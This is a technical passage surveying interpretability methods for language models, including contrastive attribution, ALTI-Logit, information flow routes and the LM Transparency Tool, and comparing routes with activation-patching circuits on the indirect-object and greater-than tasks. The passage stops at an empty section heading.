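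The last column, the logit difference, is usually the more meaningful number. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no natural zero. A logit difference of zero means that two words are equally probable, and any other difference fixes the ratio of their probabilities. Here $p(\text{is})/p(\text{are})=e^{1}$, or about 2.7. In the indirect object task, GPT-2 small's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

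Direct logit attribution measures only a component's direct contribution to the output. A head that only supplies information to a later head can score zero, even if the prediction depends heavily on it.

### Contrastive explanations

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied the same idea to input words, asking why the model predicted a target word instead of a named alternative, the foil. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) had already done this for text classifiers. A language model's choice of word settles part of speech, number, tense and meaning at once.

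Their example is "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary gradient method gives most of the credit to "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing" but doesn't explain why that verb is "barking". When the method instead explains why GPT-2 chose "barking" over the foil "crying", the credit moves to "dog". When the foil is "walking", the credit moves to "stop", presumably because people ask others to stop a nuisance.

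Yin and Neubig adapted three existing methods by replacing the target's score with the target's score minus the foil's. For erasure, their version of blank-out, this gives

$$S(x_i)=\big[q(w\mid x)-q(w\mid x_{\neg i})\big]-\big[q(f\mid x)-q(f\mid x_{\neg i})\big]$$

where $q$ is the model's output for a word, $w$ the target, $f$ the foil and $x_{\neg i}$ the input without token $i$. The other two methods are the gradient norm, which uses only the gradient's size, and gradient × input.

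To test them, they used 12 sets of sentence pairs from BLiMP and wrote rules to find the cue word, which determines the correct grammatical form, as the subject of a verb does. They ranked each sentence's tokens by score and divided one by the rank of the first cue word. The average of this number, the mean reciprocal rank, is 1 if a cue word always comes first. Random scores do quite well on short sentences, reaching 0.72 on one set.

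The contrastive versions did better overall. When GPT-2 had to choose between "herself" and "himself", the gradient norm's score rose from 0.48 to 0.81. But in some cases the contrastive version did worse. Where a noun had to agree with the determiner right before it ("this mouse"), the score for gradient × input fell from 0.98 to 0.60. The ordinary method probably scored so high because it tends to credit the last token, which in these sentences is the cue. With an adjective in between, the ordinary method scored 0.35 and the contrastive version 0.48.

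Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had ranked higher. The students were right 61.4% of the time without any explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. These gains are small. When GPT-2 had ranked the wrong word higher, the students were right only 52.3% of the time even with the best explanations, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

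### When two near-synonyms compete

The grammar tests come with a natural foil. Ordinary text doesn't, and the explanation can change completely with the alternative one picks. Suppose three input words contribute these made-up amounts to the logits of three continuations:

| Input word | "barking" | "yapping" | "walking" | "barking" minus "yapping" | "barking" minus "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
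| stop | 1.5 | 1.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| dog | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| from | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Total | 8.5 | 8.4 | 6.3 | 0.1 | 2.2 |

If these were the only candidates, "barking" would get about 50% of the probability, "yapping" 45% and "walking" 5%. The explanation for "barking" over "walking" is clear, since "stop" accounts for 91% of the difference. There is little difference to explain between "barking" and "yapping" because the three contributions nearly cancel, and a change of 0.3 in the contribution of "from" would move it from the bottom of the ranking to the top. The explanation should always include the size of the logit difference, because a heat map that rescales the scores to fill its colour range would hide how small the difference is.

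The two explanations are consistent because the foil only determines which words' scores are compared. For any method that subtracts one word's scores from another's, the explanation of "barking" over "walking" equals the explanation of "barking" over "yapping" plus that of "yapping" over "walking". The gradient norm lacks this property because the norm of a difference is not the difference of the norms.

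Yin and Neubig also found evidence that real explanations change with the foil in an orderly way. They computed explanations for common target words against 10,000 foils each and grouped the foils with similar explanations. For the target "black", one group contained mostly colours and another mostly nationalities and regions. Input words such as "relativity" helped the model choose "black" over other colours, presumably because of black holes.

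When two candidate words are near-synonyms, it is often better to ask why the model chose either of them over something else. Hanna and colleagues grouped answers in a similar way in the greater-than task by adding up the probabilities of all valid years. Erasure and gradient methods can explain a combined score like this, but direct logit attribution can't do so exactly, because a sum of probabilities doesn't split into one term per component. The choice of alternative is also disputed in activation patching, where the counterfactual input determines it.

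### Tracing the logits back to the input

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, combined direct logit attribution with the decomposition behind ALTI. They first split the output of each attention block into one vector per attended position, $T^l_{t,j}(x_j)$, where $t$ is the last position and $l$ the layer. The contribution of position $j$ to the logit of $w$ in that layer is then

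$$\Delta^l_{w\leftarrow j}=T^l_{t,j}(x_j)\,U_w$$

The simpler of their two methods, called Logit, adds up these numbers over all layers and credits the total to the input token at position $j$. This assumes that the vector at a position still represents only the token that started there. ALTI-Logit drops the assumption. It uses ALTI and rollout to estimate $m^{l-1}_{j,s}$, the share of input token $s$ in the vector at position $j$ as it enters layer $l$, and divides the credit accordingly:

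$$\Delta_{w\leftarrow s}=\sum_l\sum_j m^{l-1}_{j,s}\,\Delta^l_{w\leftarrow j}$$

In the paper's illustration of ALTI-Logit, the model predicts "time" after "Once upon a". The vector at "upon" adds 10 logits and the vector at "a" adds 4. "Upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so ALTI-Logit assigns it $10\times\tfrac12+4\times\tfrac14=6$ logits. The Logit method would assign it 10. Both methods give a total of 14 but divide it differently among the input words. A contrastive explanation subtracts each input word's contribution to the foil from its contribution to the target.

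Unlike ALTI's shares, these contributions can be negative, so a word that lowers the target's logit gets a negative score. But this fixes only the last step, because the shares $m$ are still never negative and are the same for every candidate word. ALTI-Logit therefore has the same problem as rollout with heads that read only part of a vector. It also treats the attention weights as given, and its scores for the input words leave out the logits that feed-forward blocks add.

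They tested both methods with contrastive explanations on nine of the BLiMP sets, on longer sentences with subject-verb agreement, and on indirect object identification. These are mean reciprocal ranks for GPT-2 small, where distance is the average number of tokens between the cue and the prediction:

| Task | Distance | Random | Erasure | Gradient norm | Logit | ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
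| Pronoun gender | 3.2 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Determiner next to noun | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Determiner, adjective, noun | 2.1 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| "Even … also", not "ever" | 3.2 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Subject and verb, short | 3.9 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Subject and verb, long | 16.4 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
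| Indirect object | 14.9 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Averaged over the nine BLiMP sets, Logit scores 0.73 and ALTI-Logit 0.74, compared with 0.63 for erasure and 0.55 for the gradient norm. So most of the improvement comes from following the logits. Accounting for context mixing helps when the cue is far away and hurts when a determiner is close to its noun. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version, accounting for mixing lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.62 when an adjective separates the determiner and noun.

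Both methods score below random on the "even" sentences, but this is a doubtful test because the lack of a negation rules out "ever" in these sentences, and no attribution method can highlight an absent word.

A high score here means that the explanation agrees with a grammarian's idea of the evidence, but a model could in principle rely on something else. A result from GPT-2 XL makes the scores more convincing. The cue words contributed less to the logit difference in sentences where the model preferred the wrong form, so the explanations track something that matters to the model's success.

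The indirect object task also allows a comparison with a known circuit. Ferrando and colleagues found large contributions from the correct name in two late layers, made by heads that Wang and colleagues had identified by patching. These heads include the name mover heads, as well as negative mover heads that lower the correct name's logit. So one run of the model without intervention was enough to find the end of the circuit. But the perfect score of 1.00 counts only the correct name as evidence, even though that name is correct because the *other* name is repeated. The heads that detect this repetition act by changing where later heads attend, and the decomposition treats those attention patterns as fixed.

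### Feed-forward blocks and grammar

A feed-forward block's output is also a sum, with one term $k_iv_i$ for each row $v_i$ of its second matrix. Only the number $k_i$ depends on the input. Multiplying each term by $U_w-U_f$ gives its effect on the choice between target and foil.

Ferrando and colleagues found that a few rows consistently favoured the grammatical form. One row favoured singular nouns over plural ones after "this" or "that", for example "movie" over "movies" after "William described this". Another favoured plural nouns after "these" or "those". A third favoured singular verbs after singular subjects, in both short and long sentences. They concluded that feed-forward blocks help the model predict grammatical words. They did not switch these rows off, so how much the model's predictions depend on them remains open.

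This may also explain why Logit's scores in the table show it identifying the determiner less reliably when it is next to the noun (0.74) than when an adjective separates them (0.95). In the first case the determiner is the last token, so the feed-forward blocks can use it without attention, and Logit does not attribute what they add to the determiner.

### Source and prefix in machine translation

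In a translation model, an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation word by word, using the encoder's output and the target prefix, which is the text it has already written. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) extended ALTI to cover both the source sentence and the prefix, and called the new method ALTI+. In every decoder layer, ALTI+ divides the new vector between the encoder's outputs and the residual vector, then divides the residual's share among the prefix tokens. Multiplying these shares through all the layers gives each source and prefix token a share in the next word. The sum of the source tokens' shares is called the source contribution.

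The source contribution should be low when a model hallucinates, meaning that it writes a fluent translation unrelated to the source. Inserting an unknown-word token into the prefix provoked hallucinations, and the source contribution fell as expected. It was also much lower for translation from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish.

The 2023 paper's logit method removes a limitation that ALTI+ shares with ALTI. In the German-English word-matching test that Kobayashi and colleagues also used, the best layer's error rate fell from 38.8% with ALTI's distances to 26.0% with logit contributions. The logit method does better partly because it can measure contributions to the word in the human translation, even if the model would have written another.

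Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tested ALTI+ on naturally occurring hallucinations. They used 3,415 suspicious translations, of which professional annotators had labelled 323 as hallucinations. The researchers averaged the source contribution over all the words of each translation and flagged translations with low averages. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the translations unrelated to the source, 67.4% of the flagged translations were of this type, compared with 31.0% when they used the model's average log-probability instead.

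For hallucinations of all types, however, the figure was 12.5%, slightly worse than log-probability at 13.9% and barely above the 9.5% from flagging everything. This is probably because the method uses an average, and a half-invented translation still has a fairly normal average, so the method detects little besides complete detachment. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) also built a detector from token contributions that outperformed strong classifiers based on quality estimation.

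Dale and colleagues then used the score to repair translations. They generated alternatives by randomly switching off parts of the network and kept the one with the highest source contribution. On 200 sentences, this raised the proportion of correct translations from 20% to 49%. Choosing instead by LaBSE, a separate model that compares the meaning of two sentences, raised it to 56%.

### Context, citations and facts

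Researchers at Groningen studied which parts of a longer context a model uses. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) introduced PECoRe for translation models that also see the surrounding sentences. PECoRe first finds the generated words that depend on this context by comparing the model's predictions with and without it. It then uses contrastive attribution to find the context words responsible for each generated word. The first step matters because most words in a translation don't depend on earlier sentences, and an attribution method would assign them context words anyway. The paper compared PECoRe's results with human annotations of discourse phenomena. On ordinary translations, PECoRe found both sensible and implausible uses of context.

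In *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), Qi, Sarti, Fernández and Bisazza adapted PECoRe to question answering, where a language model writes an answer from retrieved documents. Their method, MIRAGE, finds the words of the answer that depend on the documents and cites the passages that influenced them. The usual alternative is a separate model that checks which document supports the answer. They object that this checker may pick a plausible source that the answering model didn't use. Their analysis of difficult cases supports MIRAGE's faithfulness to the sources the model used, though the method inherits the weaknesses of whichever attribution method it relies on.

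*Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) describes the group's software library, which makes such analyses available for most common text-generating models. Users can choose what to explain, including the difference in probability between two words. In one demonstration, a model translated into English Turkish sentences that each contained a gender-neutral pronoun and one of 49 occupations. It chose "she" only five times. The difference between the probabilities of "she" and "he" had a rank correlation of magnitude 0.44 with the percentage of women in each occupation.

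A second demonstration examined the model's internal vectors instead of input words. Kevin Meng and colleagues had used patching to find where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They corrupted the subject's vectors, restored one internal value at a time and measured how much the right answer's probability recovered. Sarti and colleagues instead took the gradient of the contrast between a right and a wrong answer, such as "Paris" and "Rome", and multiplied it by the value at each layer and position.

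Averaged over 1,000 statements, the result closely matched the patching map, including the important region at the last word of the subject. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass per statement, whereas patching needs a new run for every value it restores. The drawback is that a gradient describes the effect of a very small change rather than the effect of replacing the whole value, as patching does.

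## Information flow routes: extracting the important part of the graph

Most of the methods so far give one score per input token, without showing which heads and feed-forward blocks carried the information. Ferrando and Voita designed information flow routes to show this for any single prediction. They use ALTI's formula to calculate each connection's share of the vector it feeds into. Then they trace back from the final vector and keep only the connections whose share exceeds a threshold. This takes one forward pass, with no gradients, counterfactual inputs or interventions.

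### Scoring the edges

Let $x^{l-1}_i$ be the vector at position $i$ as it enters layer $l$, $x^{lA}_i$ the vector after the attention block, and $x^{l}_i$ the vector after the whole layer. With two nodes per layer, every node is a plain sum of the vectors that enter it, as ALTI's formula requires.

For the feed-forward step, the sum has only two terms:

$$x^{l}_i=x^{lA}_i+\text{FFN}^{l}(x^{lA}_i)$$

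The first term is the residual edge and the second is the feed-forward edge. The attention step has many more terms:

$$x^{lA}_i=x^{l-1}_i+\sum_{h}\sum_{j\le i}a^{h}_{i,j}\,x^{l-1}_jL_j\,W^{h}_{V}W^{h}_{O}$$

As in the decomposition behind ALTI, the matrix $L_j$ represents layer normalisation with its scale held fixed, and the equation leaves out the learned biases. Each term in the double sum is a sub-edge, the part of a connection that passes through one head. At the fourteenth token of a prompt, each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 × 14 = 168 incoming sub-edges, plus the residual edge.

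Applied to the vectors entering a node, ALTI's formula gives a share $e^{h}_{i,j}$ for every sub-edge and $e^{\text{res}}_i$ for the residual edge. The share of the whole connection from $j$ to $i$ is then

$$e_{i,j}=\sum_h e^{h}_{i,j}+[i=j]\,e^{\text{res}}_i$$

where the bracket again equals one only for the token's own position.

Adding the heads' scores gives a different result from scoring the sum of their vectors. Suppose a node's residual vector is $(4,0)$ and two heads bring $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ from the same earlier token. The first head gets a share of 0.2 and the second gets nothing, so the connection has a share of 0.2 even though the two vectors cancel. *Harmonic Circuit* (2026), which applies routes to models of symbolic music, adds the heads' vectors before scoring them, so this connection would get zero. Adding the vectors first better measures the net effect of one token on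 another, but it no longer shows which head was responsible.

Routes use these single-step shares without multiplying them through the layers, and single layers are where the Value Zeroing tests found ALTI weakest.

### The search and the threshold

The search begins at the top node of the last position, whose vector the model turns into logits. It looks at the edges entering that node, keeps those above the threshold $\tau$, moves to the nodes they come from and repeats the process until it reaches the starting vectors:

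```
route = {}
current = {top node at the last position}
while current is not empty:
    below = {}
    for node in current:
        for each edge from source into node:
            if share(edge) > tau:
                add the edge to route
                add source to below
    current = below
```

An implementer also has to decide whether to apply $\tau$ to sub-edges or to summed edges. The main text of the published paper describes only a test on summed edges. In their experiments, however, Ferrando and Voita first removed every sub-edge below $\tau$, and the attention block's residual edge if it was also below $\tau$ (Appendix B.2). They then rescaled the remaining shares to sum to one before adding them across heads. An earlier version of the paper included this step in the main text. Ferrando and Voita noticed no significant difference between the two procedures.

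Filtering the sub-edges first makes the later test on attention edges redundant, because every surviving sub-edge already has a share of at least $\tau$, and rescaling and adding can only increase it. In the experiments, the threshold therefore effectively applied to single heads in the attention block but to the whole output of a feed-forward block, which makes feed-forward edges much more likely to survive. Ferrando and Voita acknowledge that feed-forward edges generally score higher because the method does not split them. They suggest that these edges could have a separate threshold, but did not try this.

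The paper gives no rule for choosing $\tau$. Its drawings of single routes in GPT-2 small use 0.04, its counts of how often each head appears in that model's routes use 0.03, and similar counts for Llama 2-7B, a larger model from Meta, use 0.01.

### A three-token example

Suppose a small model with two layers and two heads per layer predicts the next word after "The cats often". The shares below are made up, and $\tau$ is 0.04.

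The search starts at $x^2_3$, the vector at "often" after the second layer. The residual edge has a share of 0.70 and the feed-forward edge 0.30. Both survive and lead to $x^{2A}_3$, the vector at "often" after the second attention block. Seven edges enter this node:

| Source | Head 1 | Head 2 | Residual | Sum before filtering | Sum after filtering and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.02 | 0.03 | – | 0.05 | removed |
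| "cats" | 0.18 | 0.03 | – | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| "often" | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Only 0.18, 0.09 and 0.63 reach the threshold of 0.04. They add up to 0.90, so dividing each by 0.90 makes them sum to one. "The" is removed because neither head's contribution reaches the threshold, although together they contribute 0.05. If the threshold applied only to summed edges, this connection would be kept.

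The search moves down to the first layer's outputs at "cats" and "often". It never visits the first layer's output at "The", because no surviving edge leads there. At "cats", the residual edge has a share of 0.60 and the feed-forward edge 0.40, so the search keeps both. In the attention block below, the residual edge has a share of 0.90 and the four sub-edges have 0.03, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02. The search keeps only the residual edge, and rescaling raises its share to 1.00.

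At "often", the feed-forward edge has a share of only 0.03, so the search removes it. The residual edge stays at 0.97, since the appendix describes rescaling only for the attention block. In the attention block below, the residual edge has 0.72, one sub-edge from "The" has 0.18, and five others share the remaining 0.10, none with more than 0.03. The search removes those five, and rescaling raises the residual edge to 0.80 and the sub-edge from "The" to 0.20.

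Counting heads separately, 11 of the 30 edges that could have affected this prediction remain. "The" is still in the route, but only through the first layer's vector at "often".

To estimate how much a whole path contributes, one can multiply the shares along it. The path from the top node to the starting vector of "cats" that uses residual edges wherever possible has the product

$$0.70\times0.20\times0.60\times1.00=0.084$$

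Three other paths lead to "cats" through one or both of the feed-forward blocks, and all four add up to 0.20. The same calculation gives about 0.62 for "often" and about 0.16 for "The". The remaining 0.02 belonged to the feed-forward edge that the search removed.

Ferrando and Voita extract a route by comparing each edge's weight with the threshold, without multiplying weights along a path. The path to "cats" through both feed-forward blocks stays in the route because each of its edges is above 0.04, even though their product is only $0.30\times0.20\times0.40\times1.00=0.024$.

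### When many small edges do the work

Since the shares entering a node add up to one, no node can keep more than 25 incoming edges at a threshold of 0.04. The filter can therefore discard much of a node's input when many heads and positions each add a little. Suppose the residual vector supplies 30% of a node and 168 equal sub-edges supply the other 70%. Each sub-edge has a share of about 0.004, so the filter removes them all and rescales the residual edge to 1.00. The graph would then show no contribution from the token's context, even though most of its new vector came from there. Because the rescaling hides this loss, an implementation should record how much it discards at each node.

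It is hard to say how much this matters in real models, because the answer depends heavily on the method of extraction. In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) kept the threshold search but scored each edge by the length of its vector, without scaling the scores at each node. They ran 13 models on short Wikipedia passages, replaced all but the selected edges with zeros, and compared the predicted probabilities with those of the full model. In OLMo2-7B, the edges selected at one threshold made up 30% of the graph on average. These edges were enough to recover the most likely next token, but at most about the top fifth of the probability. The paper concluded that the highest-scoring edges are often not enough to reproduce a model's output.

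A few months later, the same group reported a very different figure in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026). They scaled the lengths to sum to one at each node and replaced the threshold with a fixed number of edges. Their search repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into the part of the graph already selected, until it reaches that number. For a prompt of 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, they count 5,022,103 edges that can affect the prediction. About 0.1% of the edges was enough to recover the most likely token, and 1% recovered between 40% and 60% of the probability. Recovering much more took roughly ten times as many edges.

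The two studies share several models, including OLMo2-7B, so the change in scoring and search probably explains most of the gap. The change likely matters because vectors tend to get longer in later layers, so a single cut-off on length is stricter on early layers, which supplied most of the edges in the 0.1% subgraph. If the second study is right, removing small edges does little harm to an explanation of a model's top prediction, but much more to an explanation of its full range of plausible next words.

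In both studies, Kervadec and colleagues also found that a vector's length was a better guide than its closeness to the sum. This would count against the score that routes use, but the second study changed that score. Ferrando and Voita set negative scores to zero, while Kervadec and colleagues raised all the scores at a node until none was negative. This shift gives a vector of length zero a positive score whenever another vector at the node has a negative one. Thousands of nearly empty attention edges could then take most of the total share, so we can't tell from this comparison how well the original formula would do.

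### Important to its node, unimportant to the output

The search scores each edge only by its share of the node it enters, no matter how little that node contributes to the prediction. It keeps three consecutive edges with shares of 0.05 each, although the product of their shares is only 0.000125. An edge into the top node with a share of 0.03 drops out, even though it contributes 240 times as much by this measure. Larger models have more layers in which such weak side branches can grow. A fixed budget of edges limits the size of the graph but doesn't remove this problem, because the search still ranks edges by local scores.

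An obvious remedy is to pass credit down from the top and apply the threshold to the products. *InTraVisTo* (2025), a visualisation tool, does this by dividing the flow at each node among the components below it in proportion to their contributions. This brings back rollout's problem with heads that read only part of a vector. Products may also be a poor measure of influence. *RIFT* (2026) scores each token by its single best path. In most of its datasets, adding up a resistance for each edge, as in an electrical circuit wired in series, predicted a token's influence better than multiplying the edges' weights.

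### No predicted word

The calculation in Ferrando and Voita's first example doesn't use the word "Mary", although they present the result as the route for that prediction. The search begins with the final vector, so it would return the same graph if one asked why the model gave some probability to "John". Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) point out in *Every Component Is a Lookup* that the scores routes give to input tokens also don't depend on the target word and can never be negative.

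The earlier example of "is" and "are" shows how much this can distort an explanation. Component A wrote $(3,0)$, B wrote $(0.5,1)$ and C wrote $(0,-0.5)$, for a total of $(3.5,0.5)$. The route formula gives a share of 0.86 to A, 0.14 to B and zero to C. A gets the largest share even though it raised both words equally, and the search would remove C, the only component that favoured "are". A route shows what contributed to the final vector, and much of that may be irrelevant to the choice a researcher wants to explain.

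Later methods start from a chosen word instead. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic build graphs that include output logits as nodes. Chen and colleagues start with each component's contribution to the chosen word's logit and trace these contributions backwards. The contributions can be positive or negative, so the method can show that an input token worked against the prediction.

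A version of routes could do something similar by scoring the edges into the top node by their effect on a logit difference and keeping the existing shares for the edges below. The result would depend on the chosen words only through the first step, because the lower edges would still have the same shares for every word, as in ALTI-Logit.

### Why a head attended where it did

Like ALTI, the method treats attention weights as constants. A route can show that a head copied information from "Mary" to the last position, but not why the head attended to "Mary" instead of "John". That depends on a comparison between the vectors at those positions, and the graph has no edge for this comparison.

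The indirect object circuit depends heavily on that comparison. The heads that shift the name movers' attention away from the repeated name can still appear in a route, because their output forms part of the vector at the last position. But the graph connects them to the prediction only through what they add to that vector, and does not show that they changed where the name movers attended.

Chen and colleagues tried to fill this gap. When their method traces credit back through a head, it gives a third to what the head copied and a third each to the query and the key, whose comparison produced the attention weight. The query comes from the position that is attending, and the key comes from the position that receives the attention. They ran the method on 100 indirect object prompts in GPT-2 small, starting from each of three name mover heads. The heads that steer the name movers appeared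 among the heads supplying the query every time, with a median rank of first, but among those supplying the key only 48% of the time, with a median rank of tenth. This matches what Wang and colleagues had found by path patching and is good evidence that a method without interventions can recover this kind of connection.

The equal split into thirds is a choice, though the paper reports stable results under other splits. Even when the method traces the comparison, a component's contribution is not the same as its causal effect. The method gave high credit to heads and feed-forward blocks in the first layer on every prompt, even when Chen and colleagues removed the task by using three different names. They compare these components to a bias term, which adds nearly the same thing for every input.

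### The LM Transparency Tool

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, including Ferrando and Voita, 2024) describes open-source software that displays routes in a web browser. The user picks a model and runs it on a typed or stored sentence. The tool then draws the tokens' residual streams side by side, showing only the parts that belong to the route. Circles represent representations, green lines are attention edges, and purple squares are feed-forward blocks.

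Clicking a triangle above any token switches to the route for the prediction made at that position. The tool computes the routes for all positions in advance from a single run, so they are easy to compare. In an example with DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2, some routes involve many positions and others only a few. A separate control changes the threshold $\tau$. Since there is no principled way to set $\tau$, it makes sense to vary it and check which edges persist.

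The user can then look inside individual parts of the graph:

| Click on | What the tool shows |
|---|---|
| An attention edge | The head most responsible for the edge and the importance of the other heads |
| A head | Its attention weights, its contributions, and the words it promotes or suppresses |
| A feed-forward square | The neurons that contributed most at this step, and what each one promotes or suppresses |
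| A circle | The words that the vector would predict at this point, and what the last block promoted or suppressed |

A head's attention map and contribution map can look very different because its attention weights always add up to one at each position, while its contributions add up to the head's share in the node. A head that puts most of its weight on a token but takes almost nothing from it has a strong attention map and a nearly empty contribution map. The tool ranks neurons in feed-forward blocks by their contribution, whereas earlier tools showed the most strongly activated neurons or none at all.

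The tool finds the words associated with a vector by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, even if the vector comes from an early layer. This method, known as the logit lens, partly makes up for the missing target word, since a user can check whether a head in the route promotes a particular word. For example, when OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, processes a sentence about a war that began in 1732, the tool shows that the feed-forward block in layer 10 promotes numbers above 32, much as the late feed-forward blocks do in the greater-than circuit. In another example, neurons in layer 5 suppress the current input token.

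The tool comes with models from the GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 families. Users can add other models by editing a configuration file if they are supported by TransformerLens, a widely used library for reading a model's internal values. Unsupported models require some programming. Tufanov and colleagues tested the tool with models of up to 30 billion parameters on a single machine. To process many sentences, researchers can extract the graphs from Python without the browser. The licence on Facebook Research's *LLM Transparency Tool* page allows only non-commercial use.

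Tufanov and colleagues suggest using the tool to find components that amplify bias, to check whether a model solves arithmetic problems by calculation or from memory, and to see whether it uses different routes for desired and undesired behaviour. They do not test these uses. If a model's routes for a correct and an incorrect sum differ in five heads, the graph can't show whether any of the five caused the error, but it gives the researcher a short list to test by patching.

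## Important in itself or important by contrast: routes compared with patching circuits

A route and a patching experiment can assign different importance to the same component without either being wrong. A route measures actual importance (the component's share in producing a given prediction), while patching measures contrastive importance (how much the output changes when the component's value is taken from a counterfactual input).

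Information flow routes and patching differ most clearly when a component produces the same output on both inputs. Patching it then has no effect, however much the component adds. Suppose one head raises the logits of all names after "John gave a drink to". It would do the same in a sentence with three different names, so patching from that sentence gives it no importance, even if the model would not predict a name without it. Conversely, a head that adds only a short vector contributes a small share of the sum, so routes give it little importance, but patching it can have a large effect if that vector changes where a later head attends.

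### Indirect object identification

Ferrando and Voita compared routes with the published circuits for both test tasks in GPT-2 small. For indirect object identification, they extracted routes at a threshold of 0.03 and counted how often each head had at least one sub-edge in the route. They then did the same for the three-name sentences that Wang and colleagues had used as counterfactual inputs.

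On the ordinary sentences, the routes consisted largely of heads from the known circuit, plus several heads outside it that appeared nearly every time. These generic heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita looked at the difference between the ordinary and three-name sentences. This fits the idea that the generic heads are important in themselves, but not by contrast, for this task. However, the evidence is a plot of how often each head appeared. Ferrando and Voita did not report an overlap score, compare the connections between heads, or remove the generic heads to check that the model depends on them.

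They also pointed to the previous token heads, which copy information about each token to the next position. These heads belong to the known circuit but were also important for the three-name sentences, so Ferrando and Voita concluded that they are not specific to the task. That is true of how often the heads are active, but what they write still matters to the task. In the circuit, a previous token head writes "John" to the position after the first "John". When "John" appears again, an induction head finds that position, which helps the model detect the repetition. With three different names, the previous token head is just as active but writes a name that never recurs. Patching detects this change in content, but a count of how often the head is active does not.

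### The 01 and 00 templates

For the greater-than task, Ferrando and Voita compared the original sentences with versions in which the starting year ended in "01", as in the counterfactual input of Hanna and colleagues, or in "00". On the original sentences, the circuit's heads were again among the most important, along with many others. Using "01" changed little, and every head that was important for the original task remained important. With "00", the greater-than heads became less important.

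Ferrando and Voita argue that a sentence with 1701 as the start year still requires greater-than reasoning, because an ending such as "00" would not fit. In their view, this contradicts the original work and shows that patching is fragile, since its results depend on which template a researcher chooses.

But the two findings are compatible. Hanna and colleagues chose "01" so that a patched component would cause errors by favouring years above 01 instead of, say, years above 32. They weren't trying to switch the greater-than computation off, so the heads can stay active while carrying the wrong year. Their experiments support this reading. When they patched only the heads' value vectors, which determine what the heads pass on from the starting year, the circuit stopped working entirely. When they patched the queries and keys, which determine where the heads attend, performance fell by only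 15%. So most of the effect came from which year the heads passed on, and route frequencies don't measure that.

They also found that the heads attend rather weakly to the starting year when it ends in "01". This should reduce the heads' contributions, but a count of how often a head's contribution exceeds 0.03 would not show any reduction that leaves it above that threshold.

The "00" result has another possible explanation. GPT-2 splits "1732" into the tokens "17" and "32", but keeps "1700" as a single token because the string is common. Hanna and colleagues excluded such years for this reason. With ordinary tokenisation, a sentence that starts in 1700 has no separate token for the last two digits, where the greater-than heads normally attend. Forcing the split would give the model a pair of tokens that never occurs in normal text. In either case, the heads could become less active for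 reasons unrelated to greater-than reasoning.

The templates also require nearly the same reasoning. If the end year must be later than the starting year, 98 of the 100 two-digit endings are valid after 1701 and 99 after 1700.

### The case against patching

Ferrando and Voita give four reasons for avoiding patching: people have to design the templates, the results vary with the template, patching takes a lot of compute, and self-repair distorts the effects.

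Patching with templates makes it hard to study ordinary text, because someone has to write suitable sentences and matching counterfactuals for each task. Routes work on any sentence, which is probably their greatest practical advantage. But Ferrando and Voita needed the same templates to separate task-specific heads from generic ones, because a single route doesn't show which of its parts are specific to a task. Some interventions also work without a designed counterfactual. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) lists replacing a component's value with its average over general text and replacing it with its value from an unrelated input.

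Patching results should vary with the template, because the counterfactual defines the question. Wang and colleagues used this to study the heads that detect the repeated name. When they patched in these heads' outputs from sentences where the position signal was different, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the later heads that steer attention. When they instead used sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, the fall was less than 8% as large. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments could conclude that the heads were essential or irrelevant, depending on which one. Together, the experiments show that the heads pass on the repeated name's position, not its identity. The objection that results vary with the template has more force against papers that present "the circuit" for a task without saying what they compared it with.

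The argument about computing time rests on a comparison with ACDC, an automated search that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. ACDC goes through the model's edges and removes each one whose replacement barely changes the output. Conmy and colleagues reported that this took 8 minutes on one GPU for 50 indirect object examples. Ferrando and Voita extracted their routes in 5 seconds, which is 96 times faster. They took the ACDC figure from its paper, however, so the hardware may have differed.

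"Information Flow Routes: Automatically Interpreting Language Models at Scale" describes its method as about a hundred times faster than patching, but the figure applies only to the ACDC search. The paper includes no timings for gradient-based approximations of patching, such as edge attribution patching, which it mentions as concurrent work. These methods estimate the effects of all edges from a few runs, so the advantage over them is likely to be much smaller.

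### When one head covers for another

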